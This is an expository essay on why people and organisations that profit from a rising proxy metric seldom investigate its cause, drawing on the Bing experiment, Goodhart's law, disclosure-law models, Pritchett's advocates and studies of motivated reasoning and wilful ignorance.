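# Why people who profit from a rising metric have little reason to ask why it rises

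## What can make a number rise

Organisations often judge their work by a number because they cannot directly see the thing they care about. Schools use test scores to judge learning, and search engines use query counts to judge usefulness. Such a number is a proxy, and the thing it stands for is the goal. A proxy may rise because the goal has advanced, or for reasons that are unrelated to the goal or even harm it. An inquiry, the work of finding out why a proxy moved, takes time and money. The decision to start one often lies with a beneficiary, a person or body that gains when the proxy rises, whether or not the goal has advanced.

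A proxy and its goal can even move in opposite directions. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that split users at random between the existing version of the site and a changed one to compare what the two groups did. A bug gave one group very poor search results. In that group, distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%.

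Both quantities mattered to Bing's top executives, whose two main long-term goals were Bing's share of all search queries and its revenue per search. People on many projects had incentives to increase them. Anyone who took the experiment at face value would have kept the bug.

When the main results were bad, people had to search again, so queries went up. The advertisements beside the results were no worse than before, so they looked better by comparison and people clicked on them more. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, takes more money for a while, and then gradually loses customers to competitors.

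### Splitting the query count into its factors

Query share is the number of distinct queries on Bing in a month divided by the number on all search engines. ("Distinct" means that a user who repeats the same query within half an hour counts once.) Bing could easily measure only the top half of that fraction, so the team took the top half apart:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

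A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity.

Users per month cannot help to judge an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many users go into each group. If the split differs greatly from the plan, there is probably a bug. Sessions per user should rise, since satisfied people come back. Distinct queries per session should fall, since a person who finds the answer on the first attempt doesn't need to try another query. But queries per session also fall when people give up, so the team wanted this number low only if users finished what they came to do.

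So the executives' number was the product of sessions per user, where a rise is good, and queries per session, where a rise is usually bad. Suppose a user has 10 sessions a month with 3 queries in each, or 30 queries in all. A bug that pushes queries per session to 3.3 raises the total to 33, an increase of 10%. An improvement that answers the user's question in 2.7 queries and brings the user back for 10.5 sessions lowers the total to about 28.

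The team made sessions per user a key part of the criterion for launching a change, and recommended counting revenue only where engagement does not suffer. They would have preferred tasks per user, but had no good way to tell where one task ends and the next begins. Their choice also depends on a better experience eventually bringing in more users, an assumption that no such experiment can check.

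Sessions per user is itself a proxy, and it responds slowly. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) reports an experiment in which a large commercial search engine deliberately gave one randomly chosen group of users an older, inferior ranking of results for 47 days in early 2011. The experiment enrolled 2.2 million people in total. Queries per session rose by over 2% on the first day. Sessions per user also rose for three days before beginning to fall, and the difference between the groups took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. Among users who had run into badly degraded results, sessions eventually fell by as much as 20%. A team that stopped on day three would have seen the approved metric rise even though the search results were worse. Song and colleagues advise experimenters "not to celebrate too early".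 That is fair advice, but running an experiment for longer only helps people who are willing to see the early gain disappear.

### The possible causes of a rise

Bad results that force people to search again are one cause among many. A rise in a proxy can come from any of these:

- A real gain, where the goal advanced and the proxy followed. Microsoft's property site tested six designs for its "Find a home" box, and the winner raised revenue per user by almost 10% because more visitors clicked through to the partner sites that paid for referrals.
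- Chance, including regression to the mean. A tutoring scheme that admits only the lowest scorers will usually see their scores rise at the next test, even if the tutoring does nothing.
- A changed population. In the degraded search engine that Song and colleagues studied, the share of queries that led to a click fell among affected users and then recovered, because they had started to bring it mostly easy queries, such as the name of a site they wanted to visit.
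- A changed instrument. Microsoft added code that ran when a user clicked on a search result and slowed the page slightly, and recorded clicks went up; a delay of that sort gives the tracking signal more time to reach the server, so fewer clicks go missing from the record.
- Effort moved from unmeasured work. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, recall Soviet factories that pursued their output targets and neglected quality.
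- Gaming, meaning deliberate action that raises the proxy without serving the goal. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, imagines a teacher who gives marks for the number of questions students ask in class, and students who then ask questions that get in the way of learning.
- Fabrication. A teacher simply alters the grades, an example that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use.
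- A counterproductive cause, which raises the proxy by damaging the goal. The Bing bug is one.

These causes overlap. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more of them than before. The breeding was both gaming and a counterproductive cause. Nobody at Bing was gaming anything, so even a manager who rightly trusts the staff completely has a reason to ask why the number went up.

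Regression to the mean needs a little more explanation, because it can produce a gain when nobody has done anything. It is the tendency of an extreme reading to be followed by a less extreme one through chance alone. Manheim and Garrabrant give the simplest model, in which the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise. Whoever selects cases with a high M selects good cases and lucky cases together, and the luck does not carry over to the next reading. If the goal and the noise both follow bell curves, are independent of each other, and the noise averages zero, a standard result gives the best estimate of G for a case with reading m:

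estimate of G = average + (m − average) × variance of G / (variance of G + variance of noise)

If the noise varies as much as the goal does, the fraction is one half. A school that scores 10 points above average is then, on the best estimate, really 5 points above it, and if nothing else changes, its next score will on average be 5 points lower. Similarly, a school that scores 10 points below average will on average gain 5 points the next year, so if a programme picks the worst schools, their scores will on average rise even if the programme has no effect.

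From the outside, many of these causes are indistinguishable. Bevan and Hood make the point about public services run by targets, with the English health service as their case. Suppose that a central office reads that an organisation has met its targets, and does not know how honest the organisation is. Four states of affairs fit the report:

1. All is well, in the work that the targets measure and in the work that they do not.
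2. The measured work is good, but at the cost of unacceptably poor work where nobody measures.
3. The measured figures look fine, but what people did to get them is at odds with the purpose of the targets. Bevan and Hood call this "hitting the target and missing the point".
4. The organisation missed its targets and hid the fact, by exploiting loose definitions or by making up data.

Bevan and Hood's four outcomes cover only how organisations respond to targets. A number can also rise through luck or a change in the population or the measuring instrument, so the central office is in a somewhat worse position than the list suggests. Bevan and Hood also borrow a useful distinction between "dials", indicators that can be read straight off, and "tin openers", which only show where to start investigating. On the view they quote, most indicators are tin openers. Such indicators are of little use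 to an organisation that never investigates.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two well-known laws cover part of this subject. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the first in 1975. Central banks had begun to set policy by whichever measure of the money supply had tracked incomes most steadily, and that relationship had then broken down. Goodhart's law holds that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that such a regularity can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

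Campbell's law, from the American social scientist Donald Campbell, is about people more than statistics. The more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the harder people will try to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the activity it should monitor. The popular version of both laws, which Manheim credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

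A target can remain informative for a while, and some of the gains it produces are real, so the popular version of Goodhart's law is too strong. It also obscures the different ways a metric can fail, of which Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four. Selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. Pushing a proxy to extremes can take a system into conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. An intervention can itself break the causal link between the two, as when so many windmills go up in one place that they slow the wind their builders had measured. Other agents, with goals of their own, can also exploit the metric. Only this last mechanism requires someone to act against the interests of the person who set the metric.

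Neither law, as worded, addresses who would notice that a proxy and a goal have diverged, or whether that person would want to know. In a later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls his original remark a "humorous, throwaway line" and adds that authorities who set a target often feel an incentive to show that they have met it. They can change their own behaviour to meet it, or they can hold back from acting when they see that the people they regulate are manipulating the outcome, so as to claim a "success".

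### Gaming and not asking

Gaming a metric means doing something to change it, which is different from not asking why it rose, and the two may involve different people. For example, a hospital manager who reclassifies patients to meet a waiting-time target is gaming the figure. An official who receives the improved figure, wonders about it briefly and passes it on to the minister without asking why it improved is not.

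In what Bevan and Hood call the "Nelson's eye" game, people at the centre of government do not look for evidence of gaming or measurement problems that might call reported successes into question. The name comes from the well-known story that Admiral Nelson put his telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing a signal he did not like. Bevan and Hood say only that someone "with a suspicious mind" could infer such behaviour from the lack of any systematic audit of English health targets. They are right to be cautious, since there may have been no audit because audits were expensive or because nobody had thought of it. Manheim mentions another innocent explanation, that managers can come to treat a measure as if it were the goal itself, in which case they would see nothing to ask about.

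The two behaviours can also occur separately. An official may decline to examine a gain that happens to be real, and then report it as a success without knowing that the number is accurate.

People who benefit from a rising number do sometimes investigate it. The Microsoft team spent weeks or months of several people's time on each of its puzzling results, including results that looked like good news. It had reason to, because single experiments at Bing could shift annual revenue by millions of dollars, and the team estimated that reversing one mistake could pay for a whole group of analysts. As the owner of the search engine, Microsoft also stood to lose the users that bad search results drove away. The analysts had built the experimentation platform and were judging other teams' work, which made bad news easier to deliver. They joked that their job was to tell other teams that "their new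 baby is ugly". Some people investigate even when the answer will hurt them. Bevan and Hood cite a London hospital trust that twice reported its own failures in heart and lung transplants and suspended the programme itself.

People who profit from a rising metric have little incentive to ask why it rose when four conditions hold together. First, their reward depends on the metric and, within the period that matters to them, not on the goal it stands for. Second, those who grant the reward already accept the rise as real, so a reassuring answer would add almost nothing. Third, an unwelcome answer would put the reward at risk. Fourth, no one else is likely to find the cause first and make the failure to ask look worse than the answer. If one of these conditions fails, the incentive to ask may return, and its strength will depend on the case. A weak incentive to ask does not imply that these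 people are dishonest or that the gain is false.

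## What the beneficiary gains and loses by asking

The four conditions fit into a single inequality, and putting numbers into it shows how strong the pull against asking can be. The numbers here are an invented illustration, chosen to keep the sums easy. Suppose that a proxy has risen, that everyone so far accepts the rise as real, and that the beneficiary is deciding whether to look into it. Let

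- p be the chance that the gain is real,
- B the reward if others credit the gain,
- q the chance that others later expose the gain if it is false,
- L the beneficiary's loss if they do, including any part of B that has to go back,
- v the extra value to the beneficiary of a gain that an inquiry has confirmed,
- c the cost of the inquiry.

Assume also that the inquiry always finds the truth, that the beneficiary must disclose what it finds, and that a gain disclosed as false earns nothing. The average payoffs are then:

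| | The gain is real (chance p) | The gain is false (chance 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary does not ask | B | B − qL |
| Beneficiary asks | B + v − c | −c |

Over both columns, not asking is worth B − (1 − p)qL and asking is worth p(B + v) − c. Asking pays when

(1 − p)(qL − B) + pv > c

The bracket compares the average loss from exposure, qL, with the reward a false gain brings as long as nobody checks it. The term pv is what the beneficiary can expect to gain from good news.

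Take p = 0.7, B = 100, q = 0.1, L = 300, v = 5 and c = 5. Exposure costs 30 on average if the gain is false, and the reward is 100, so the left side is 0.3 × (30 − 100) + 0.7 × 5 = −17.5. That is below 5, and the beneficiary does not ask. (In full, not asking is worth 91 and asking 68.5.)

Since the left side is negative, the beneficiary would not ask even if asking were free, and would give up as much as 17.5 to avoid the answer. This is wilful ignorance, which means avoiding available and relevant information because knowing it would leave them worse off.

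Suppose the beneficiary works for an organisation that would lose 500 by acting on a false gain, for example by extending a useless programme to every branch. The same inquiry is worth 0.3 × 500 − 5 = 145 to the organisation, provided the answer comes in time to stop the extension. If the organisation lets the beneficiary decide whether to ask, it forgoes that 145, because asking would leave the beneficiary 22.5 worse off.

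Raising the chance of exposure reverses the result. With q = 0.5, the left side becomes 0.3 × (150 − 100) + 3.5 = 18.5, and the beneficiary asks. The break-even point is q = 0.35, which is a high chance of exposure for an office where nobody else has the data.

At least while exposure remains unlikely, the more a beneficiary doubts that the gain is real, the more they stand to lose by asking about it. At q = 0.1, the left side is −2.5 for a beneficiary who is 90% sure that the gain is real and −32.5 for one who thinks the chances are even. The organisation, by contrast, has more reason to want an inquiry as the doubt grows, since the inquiry is worth 45 to it in the first case and 245 in the second.

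### When the beneficiary can hide the answer

Many beneficiaries have no duty to disclose what they find, or could ignore one, so they can publish good news and bury bad news. But a beneficiary who finds a false gain and buries the finding is in the same position as one who never asked, minus the cost of the inquiry. Asking can bring in only the value of a confirmed gain, pv = 3.5, and it costs 5. The beneficiary still loses by asking, though now by only 1.5, and would ask if the inquiry cost less than 3.5.

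People usually punish a cover-up more harshly than a mistake. Let K be the loss on exposure for someone who knew, with K larger than L. The left side is then

pv − (1 − p)q(K − L)

With K = 600 this comes to 3.5 − 9 = −5.5. If K goes above 1,000, the expected penalty for hiding a false gain exceeds the reward, so a beneficiary who found one would disclose it. The calculation is then the same as under a duty to disclose, which returns the left side to −17.5. A heavier punishment for knowing therefore lowers the left side from 3.5 to −17.5 and never makes asking more attractive. It discourages people from hiding what they find, but it also discourages them from finding anything, unless the law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as some legal doctrines do.

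If anything, the calculations make asking look better than it is. They assume q is the same for people who asked and people who didn't, even though an inquiry leaves behind emails, drafts and witnesses.

### Duties to disclose

Economists have worked out the same effect for firms that test their own products. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, conclude that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". In their model, testing costs nothing. If disclosure is voluntary, a seller loses nothing by testing, because it can keep quiet about a bad result. Buyers know this and take silence as a sign of a bad result, so the seller does better to publish. If disclosure is mandatory, buyers can infer that a law-abiding seller who says nothing has not tested. They then treat the product as average, and a seller who is content with that can choose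 not to test.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) adds a cost of testing that differs from firm to firm. Each firm makes one product and can learn how much harm it will do only by paying for a test. Buyers know the distribution of possible harms but cannot tell whether a silent firm doesn't know its product's harm or is hiding it. Firms do not have to compensate anyone for the harm.

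In an example with invented figures, a firm's profit is (10 − h)²/4, where h is the harm that buyers expect. This is what a single seller earns when production is free and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. The true harm is equally likely to be 2 or 6, so an untested product has an expected harm of 4. Testing costs 1.2 for half the firms and 8 for the other half.

With a duty to disclose, a firm that tests earns 16 if the harm is 2 and 4 if it is 6, or 10 on average. A firm that doesn't test earns 9. The test is therefore worth 1, less than the 1.2 it costs, so no firm tests.

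Without the duty, the firms with cheap tests run them, and the ones that find a harm of 6 keep quiet. Two-thirds of the silent firms don't know their harm and one-third are hiding a bad result, so buyers expect a harm of about 4.67 from a silent firm, which earns about 7.1. A firm that tests earns 16 after good news and 7.1 after bad news. The test is now worth about 4.4, more than before, because bad news no longer costs the firm anything and because firms that don't test earn less now that buyers suspect them.

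Polinsky and Shavell prove that, in their model, a test is always worth more to the firm when it may keep the result to itself. They do not conclude that disclosure duties are a mistake. A duty gives buyers everything firms know, but firms learn more when they are free to keep quiet, and either effect can be larger. In the example, the average product yields buyers and firms a combined 13.5 with the duty and 13.4 without it, after subtracting the cost of tests, so the duty does slightly better even though it stops all testing.

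A regulator could avoid the problem by also requiring the tests, but only if it knows which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, who must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but don't have to test them with a heavier one.

Enforcement makes the trade-off sharper. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models an agency that inspects firms that have reported nothing, and fines a firm only if it tested its product and hid a bad result. A firm that never tested pays no fine, even if the inspector finds that its product is harmful. This is the case where K is larger than L, and the fine is the extra loss. Large enough fines or frequent enough inspections make firms disclose the results they have. Enforcement also reduces the number of firms that test, even when the fine is too small to stop any firm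 from hiding a bad result.

In this model, inspection also raises what a silent firm earns without a test, because buyers think better of its product when an inspector visits and finds nothing. Dahm and colleagues find cases in which the best fine is below the maximum, because the maximum would stop testing in some market where selective reporting is better than no testing. Still, most of the examples they tried favoured some enforcement.

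The models differ on whether an inquiry can leave the beneficiary worse off, which matters a good deal for metrics. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a test always has some value, even when the firm must disclose the result, because a firm that knows the harm can adjust its price accordingly. In the first calculation, a free inquiry had negative value for the beneficiary. An example from Dahm and colleagues explains the difference. A single customer buys the product once the chance that it is safe passes some threshold. If the chance is already past that threshold, the firm earns as much as it would with a proven product, so a test whose result it must publish cannot raise its earnings but could lose it the sale.

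When an employer pays a bonus in full on the reported number, the manager gains nothing by testing whether the improvement is real, because a verified gain earns no more than an unverified one. Where the reward keeps rising with the payer's confidence in the number, a duty to disclose the results discourages testing less.

In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) studies sellers and buyers who can learn what a thing is worth before trading it. Some of what they learn helps one party at the other's expense and creates no value. In his model, people have too much incentive to acquire information when they are free to keep it to themselves, and requiring sellers to disclose what they know is desirable.

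That result depends on both sides starting out equally informed. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) shows that mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome when owners know more about their assets than buyers do before anyone investigates. Beneficiaries of a metric are usually in that position, since they run the programme and have a fair idea of where its numbers come from.

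All of this evidence comes from theoretical models, which show what a profit-seeking firm would do under stated assumptions but not how many tests real firms have cancelled. The models do give a reason to expect that a rule about publishing test results will also affect whether firms run the tests.

### Pritchett's advocates

So far the reward has been a fixed sum that others pay once they see the number rise. In politics the sum depends on what people believe, and an advocate can influence those beliefs directly. Lant Pritchett, a development economist who had spent about a dozen years at the World Bank, uses this in *It pays to be ignorant* (2002) to explain why governments so rarely evaluate their programmes rigorously. His "advocates" are the public sector's equivalent of entrepreneurs. They believe in a particular programme and want it to receive as much money as possible.

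An advocate has to win over three audiences. Core supporters need little persuading because they care deeply about the cause or have a stake in it, such as a contract to deliver the goods. The general public, in the middle, must give up some of their own money and want to know that it does some good. Hard-headed economists set a high standard of effectiveness and accept only a rigorous trial as evidence.

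With enough money to start, the advocate can either pay for a rigorous trial, in which chance decides who receives the programme, or run a small pilot and spend the rest on promotion. The better choice depends mainly on how effective the advocate privately expects the programme to be and on how generous the public is.

Suppose the public will pay for a school programme if they think it adds at least 10 days of attendance per child each year. (These figures are not Pritchett's.) An encouraging pilot and good publicity have persuaded them that it adds 12, but the programme's advocate privately expects 8. A trial would probably lower the public's estimate to about 8, and the programme would lose its funding. An advocate who expected 15 would want the trial, since it would raise the public's estimate and win the economists' support as well. The trial would also be fairly safe for the advocate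 who expects 8 if the public required only 6 days.

Advocates gain from evaluating programmes with large effects that show up clearly in a trial, such as vaccination or Mexico's PROGRESA, which paid poor families to keep their children in school and take them to clinics. Most programmes have smaller effects that are harder to detect. If the public is not very generous, few programmes would win its support on honest figures, and advocates do better to spend the evaluation budget on promotion. The advocates in Pritchett's model may sincerely believe that the programme helps people and still see that a credible estimate could make it lose its budget.

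In the inequality, B is now the budget that the public will support, and c includes the promotion that the advocate gives up to pay for the trial. Most of v comes from the economists, who withhold support until they see proof, so a confirmed gain is worth more with them than an unconfirmed one. The advocate therefore has a good reason to evaluate where economists control the money, but v is small where the money comes from the middle group.

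In Pritchett's account, advocates rarely pay for rigorous trials of rival programmes or leak bad results that rivals have withheld. An advocate with a strong programme could do either, and such competition ought to break this arrangement, but advocates depend on each other. They share a coalition whose message is that aid works and that the world needs more of it, and bad news about one programme makes the public doubt the rest. An advocate who leaks can also expect the others to leak in return. Advocates therefore tacitly agree not to publicise unfavourable findings, which keeps q low for every member and makes it safer for each of them not to evaluate.

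The scarcity of evaluations fits this model, but it also fits others. An essay in Boston Review points out that much of an evaluation's benefit goes to other agencies and countries that might run the same programme, and an agency can leave this out when it weighs its own costs and benefits. It also says that staff at aid agencies and education ministries are rewarded for getting programmes running. Easterly (2002), in *The Cartel of Good Intentions*, similarly argues that aid bureaucracies came to define their output as money disbursed, and so produced many glossy reports and few evaluations after the fact. On these accounts, agencies don't evaluate because they gain too little from it, whether or not anyone fears the results.

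The two explanations predict different responses when a competent outsider offers a free evaluation. If an agency avoids evaluations only because it is unwilling to pay for knowledge that benefits others, it should accept. An advocate of the kind Pritchett describes, with a middling programme, should refuse or make an excuse to delay. The scarcity of evaluations alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and both could easily be true of the same agency.

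### Reputation, repeated dealings and early repair

A serious objection is that these beneficiaries are unrealistically short-sighted. They collect one reward, and they either hand over an unwelcome answer or hide it. Most people deal with the same employers and customers for years, want to be trusted, and would rather find a fault while they can still fix it. The objection is often right. Each part of it affects a different part of the inequality, so we can see how much each would have to contribute at the first set of values.

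A reputation raises L, because a beneficiary who is exposed then loses future trust as well as the present reward. If nothing else changed, L would have to rise from 300 to more than 1,050 before asking was worthwhile. A scientist or fund manager with decades of work ahead might well face losses of that size, but a manager whose next employer will never hear about the matter does not. Reputation can also raise v, if people give more weight to the claims of someone known to check them. If only v changed, it would have to rise from 5 to a little over 37 for asking to be worthwhile.

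Repeated dealings mostly raise q. If others have a 10% chance of exposing a false gain each year, the chance over five years is about 41%, which is above the break-even point of 35%. Over two years it is only 19%. The relevant period is how long the beneficiary could still bear the loss, so someone who expects to change jobs in two years should use the lower figure. Repetition can also weaken the case for asking, because if a false gain keeps earning its reward every year, B grows along with q.

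Early repair reduces the B in the bracket. The calculation assumed that a gain disclosed as false earns nothing, so the beneficiary gives up the whole reward. If finding the fault early lets the beneficiary correct it and still earn 80, the loss is only 20, and the left side becomes 0.3 × (30 − 20) + 3.5 = 6.5, just enough to cover the cost of asking. An employer can offset the same term by paying people for admitting that a gain was false, and at these values the payment would have to exceed 75 to make asking worthwhile. This may be cheap for an organisation that stands to lose 500, but it also pays people something for producing false gains.

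Repair is worth even more when the beneficiary can do it quietly. Suppose a fix costs 10, removes all risk of exposure, and does not have to be disclosed. The beneficiary keeps the reward, and the left side is 3.5 + 0.3 × (30 − 10) = 9.5, so asking is worthwhile even when q is 0.1. If the beneficiary had to disclose the same fault and got no reward for fixing it, the fault would go unexamined. Much ordinary quality control probably consists of quiet repairs of this kind.

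Sometimes the beneficiary bears the loss from a fault whether or not anyone proves what the beneficiary knew. Polinsky and Shavell find that this happens under strict liability, a rule that makes a firm pay for all the harm its product does, however careful the firm was. Buyers know they will be compensated, so bad news doesn't deter them, and a duty to disclose doesn't affect the firm's testing. The firm still wants to know the harm because it needs to set a price that covers the claims. In the inequality, q is close to 1 and knowing carries no extra penalty. If buyers can also reduce the harm by taking care, the firm has a reason to volunteer bad news, since warned buyers have fewer accidents and the firm pays less compensation.

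## How people check welcome results less than unwelcome ones

The beneficiary in these calculations works out what they could lose from an answer and decides not to ask. Most people are never so deliberate, and many who leave a gain unexamined sincerely want to know whether it is real. They may still fail to ask because they accept welcome results on weaker evidence than unwelcome ones, stop looking once an answer pleases them, or avoid the information altogether. Asymmetric scrutiny is the general name for checking unwelcome results harder than welcome ones.

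### Accepting good news on weaker evidence

In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their own saliva for a made-up enzyme deficiency. The researchers told some students that the yellow test strip would turn green if they were healthy, and others that it would turn green if they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so everyone saw the same evidence. Students for whom an unchanged strip was bad news took longer to decide that the test had finished and were more likely to repeat it. They also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the result.

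In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised a card puzzle that measures this more sharply, because it has a right answer. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule to test is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right cards to turn over are E and 7, since only they could break the rule. Many people turn over the 4, which cannot break it, and leave the 7 alone. Typically only about 20% of people solve the puzzle.

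In *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) gave 44 Cornell University students a version of the task that included a personal threat. A questionnaire first classified each student as having strong, changeable emotions or not. The students then chose two of four cards to test a claim that everyone of one emotional type, in a sample of monks and rabbis, had died early. The type named in the claim was assigned at random. Of the students whose own type was said to die early, 46% chose the correct cards, compared with 10% of the others. Random choices would be correct 17% of the time.

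In a second experiment, 80 students tested stereotypes such as "all women are bad drivers" and could choose as many cards as they liked. Among students testing a negative stereotype of their own group, 52% were right, compared with 16% for a negative stereotype of another group, 14% for a flattering one of their own group and 20% for a flattering one of another group. Gilovich attributes the difference to people asking "Can I believe this?" of a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" of one they don't.

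Students tested flattering claims about themselves roughly as badly as claims that had nothing to do with them, although the groups with flattering claims had only 14 and 10 members, too few to reveal a modest difference. They were much better at checking claims that were bad news for them. A manager therefore doesn't need any special bias to leave a welcome rise unexamined. Most people fail to look for the case that would prove a claim wrong, and an official with no stake in the number could easily do the same.

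Paying for correct answers may not help. Dawson and colleagues note that people offered money tend to be "highly motivated but largely unsuccessful" at the card puzzle. Kunda (1990), however, reviewed a much wider range of experiments and reports that people who want to be accurate put in more effort and attend more closely to the relevant information. Effort is presumably less useful to people who don't know where to look. The threatened students looked in the right place because they wanted to find an exception, and Dawson and colleagues don't claim that these students understood the logic better.

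### Stopping when the answer is pleasing

People solving the card puzzle have all the evidence in front of them, but at work someone has to gather it and decide when they have enough. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, argues that this decision is as open to bias as the search itself. Motivated stopping means ending a search because you like the best answer so far, while motivated continuation means asking for more evidence because you don't.

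Yudkowsky's example of motivated continuation is R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, who insisted that nobody had established that smoking causes lung cancer. Fisher smoked, and tobacco firms employed him as a consultant. He may have sincerely thought the evidence inadequate, and it is hard to object to someone who asks for more research. Yudkowsky suggests considering how much time and money it would take to get the missing evidence. It is suspicious when someone settles on a comfortable answer while plenty of evidence remains that would be quick and cheap to gather, or puts off an uncomfortable answer until an expensive study reports years later.

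Ditto and Lopez also observed when people stopped looking for evidence. Their participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it unflattering. According to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News, people who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept going in the hope of finding something nice to say.

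Stopping checks at the first favourable result can mislead everyone, even if each check is honest. Suppose a check on a gain comes out favourable 80% of the time if the gain is real and 30% of the time if it is false. Someone who thinks the gain is equally likely to be real or false, then hears that a single planned check was favourable, should put the chance of a real gain at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%.

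If the office repeats the check up to four times, independently, and stops at the first favourable result, a false gain passes with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, and a real one passes almost every time. Learning that a check confirmed the gain should then raise the estimated probability that the gain is real from 50% to only 57%.

The harm comes from reporting only the last check. Anyone who saw all four checks, three unfavourable and then one favourable, would put the chance of a real gain at about 6%. A commenter in *Seq Rerun: Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, makes the general point that it matters whether you know the data or know only that they passed a test in which the tester could choose when to stop.

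An organisation can overestimate a programme's effect even if its branches include every study in their reports. Suppose a programme has no effect, and each study of it is equally likely to show a gain or a loss of 2 points. Each branch runs one study and reports the result if it is a gain. If it is a loss, the branch runs a second study and reports the average of the two. Half the branches will report +2, a quarter 0 and a quarter −2, so the average report is a gain of half a point. Head office can remove this bias by giving equal weight to each study instead of each branch, but it has to know how many studies each branch ran.

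One reader of Yudkowsky's essay gives the historical example of Lazzarini, who estimated π by dropping needles on ruled paper and counting how many crossed a line. His estimate was right to six decimal places, which is suspiciously good for such a crude method. The reader thinks Lazzarini dropped the needles in batches and stopped when the running total happened to give the fraction 355/113.

### Avoiding the information altogether

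Some people don't look at all, even when looking is free. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang showed this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), where participants decided how much money they and an anonymous partner would get. In the plain version, participants could take $6 and leave the partner $1, or take $5 and leave the partner $5. About three-quarters chose the even split.

In another version, participants saw that they would get $6 or $5 themselves but not what their partner would get. The partner's amounts were equally likely to be the same as in the plain version or swapped, and if they were swapped, taking $6 was better for both people. Participants could click a button to see the partner's amounts for free, but nearly half never did. When the hidden amounts were the same as in the plain version, fewer than four in ten participants chose the even split.

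A purely selfish person would take the $6 whether or not they clicked the button, so selfishness alone can't explain why so many fewer people chose the even split when they had to click to learn the facts. Some of them would apparently have chosen it if they had been shown the facts, but took the extra dollar when they could avoid knowing.

The original experiment was small. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) pooled data from more than 6,500 participants in later versions of it. On average, 40% chose not to know, and people were 15.6 percentage points less likely to act generously when they could stay ignorant than when they received the information automatically. That drop is substantial, though less than half the size of the original one. People who chose to look were also more generous than people who received the information without asking, so considerate people are probably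 more likely to look.

Finding out would have made people in these experiments less comfortable taking the larger sum, but they would not have lost a bonus or a budget. The inequality for the beneficiary left out this discomfort, which gives a conscientious person another reason not to ask. Someone who would feel obliged to give up a false gain can keep it by never learning that it is false. The money-splitting experiments don't test whether people avoid facts about their own success as readily as facts about harm to a stranger.

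### When the measure replaces the goal

A manager who avoids a question knows, at some level, that the question exists, but in surrogation managers lose sight of the goal and act as though the measure were the goal itself. For example, a hotel chain that wants satisfied guests might survey them every month. After a few years, its managers may treat the survey score as satisfaction, and prefer a change that adds two points to the score over one that guests would like better but the survey doesn't cover.

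In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Choi, Hecht and Tayler had participants act as managers and paid them on either one measure of a strategic goal or several. Those paid on one measure surrogated more, meaning that they were more inclined to treat the measure as the goal itself. A plausible reason is that several measures sometimes give conflicting results, which reminds people that none of them is the goal. In a second experiment, published in 2013, the same researchers found less surrogation among participants who had helped to choose the strategy.

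Surrogation and avoidance can look the same from outside, since in both cases nobody asks why the number rose. The hotel manager who avoids the question suspects that the score may have risen for a bad reason and would rather not have it confirmed. The manager who surrogates thinks the higher score already shows that guests are happier. In the inequality, this manager sets p, the chance that the gain is real, at 1, so the term for exposure, (1 − p)(qL − B), becomes zero. A higher chance of exposure or a heavier loss would persuade a calculating beneficiary to ask, but neither affects this manager until someone reminds them what the score was for.

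### When unequal scrutiny is reasonable

A careful person with nothing to gain would also check some results harder than others. Suppose there is good evidence that a programme has a 95% chance of working, and that any evaluation of it has a 10% chance of being wrong. Out of 1,000 such programmes, 950 would work, and 95 of those would get an unfavourable evaluation. The other 50 would fail, and 5 of those would get a favourable one. So 5 of the 860 favourable evaluations would be wrong (less than 1%), compared with 95 of the 140 unfavourable ones (about 68%), and anyone with a limited budget should recheck the unfavourable ones first. If the programme had only an even chance of working, both kinds of evaluation would be wrong 10% of the time, and this reason for treating them differently would disappear.

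Jonathan Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that science graduate students and working scientists rated research more highly when it agreed with what they already believed. Koehler invented the scientific issues the students considered and supplied their beliefs about them, so the students had no stake in the answer. He concluded that Bayesian reasoning, which combines new evidence with what was already known, might justify the pattern. Edwards and Smith (1996) similarly found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs and judge them weaker.

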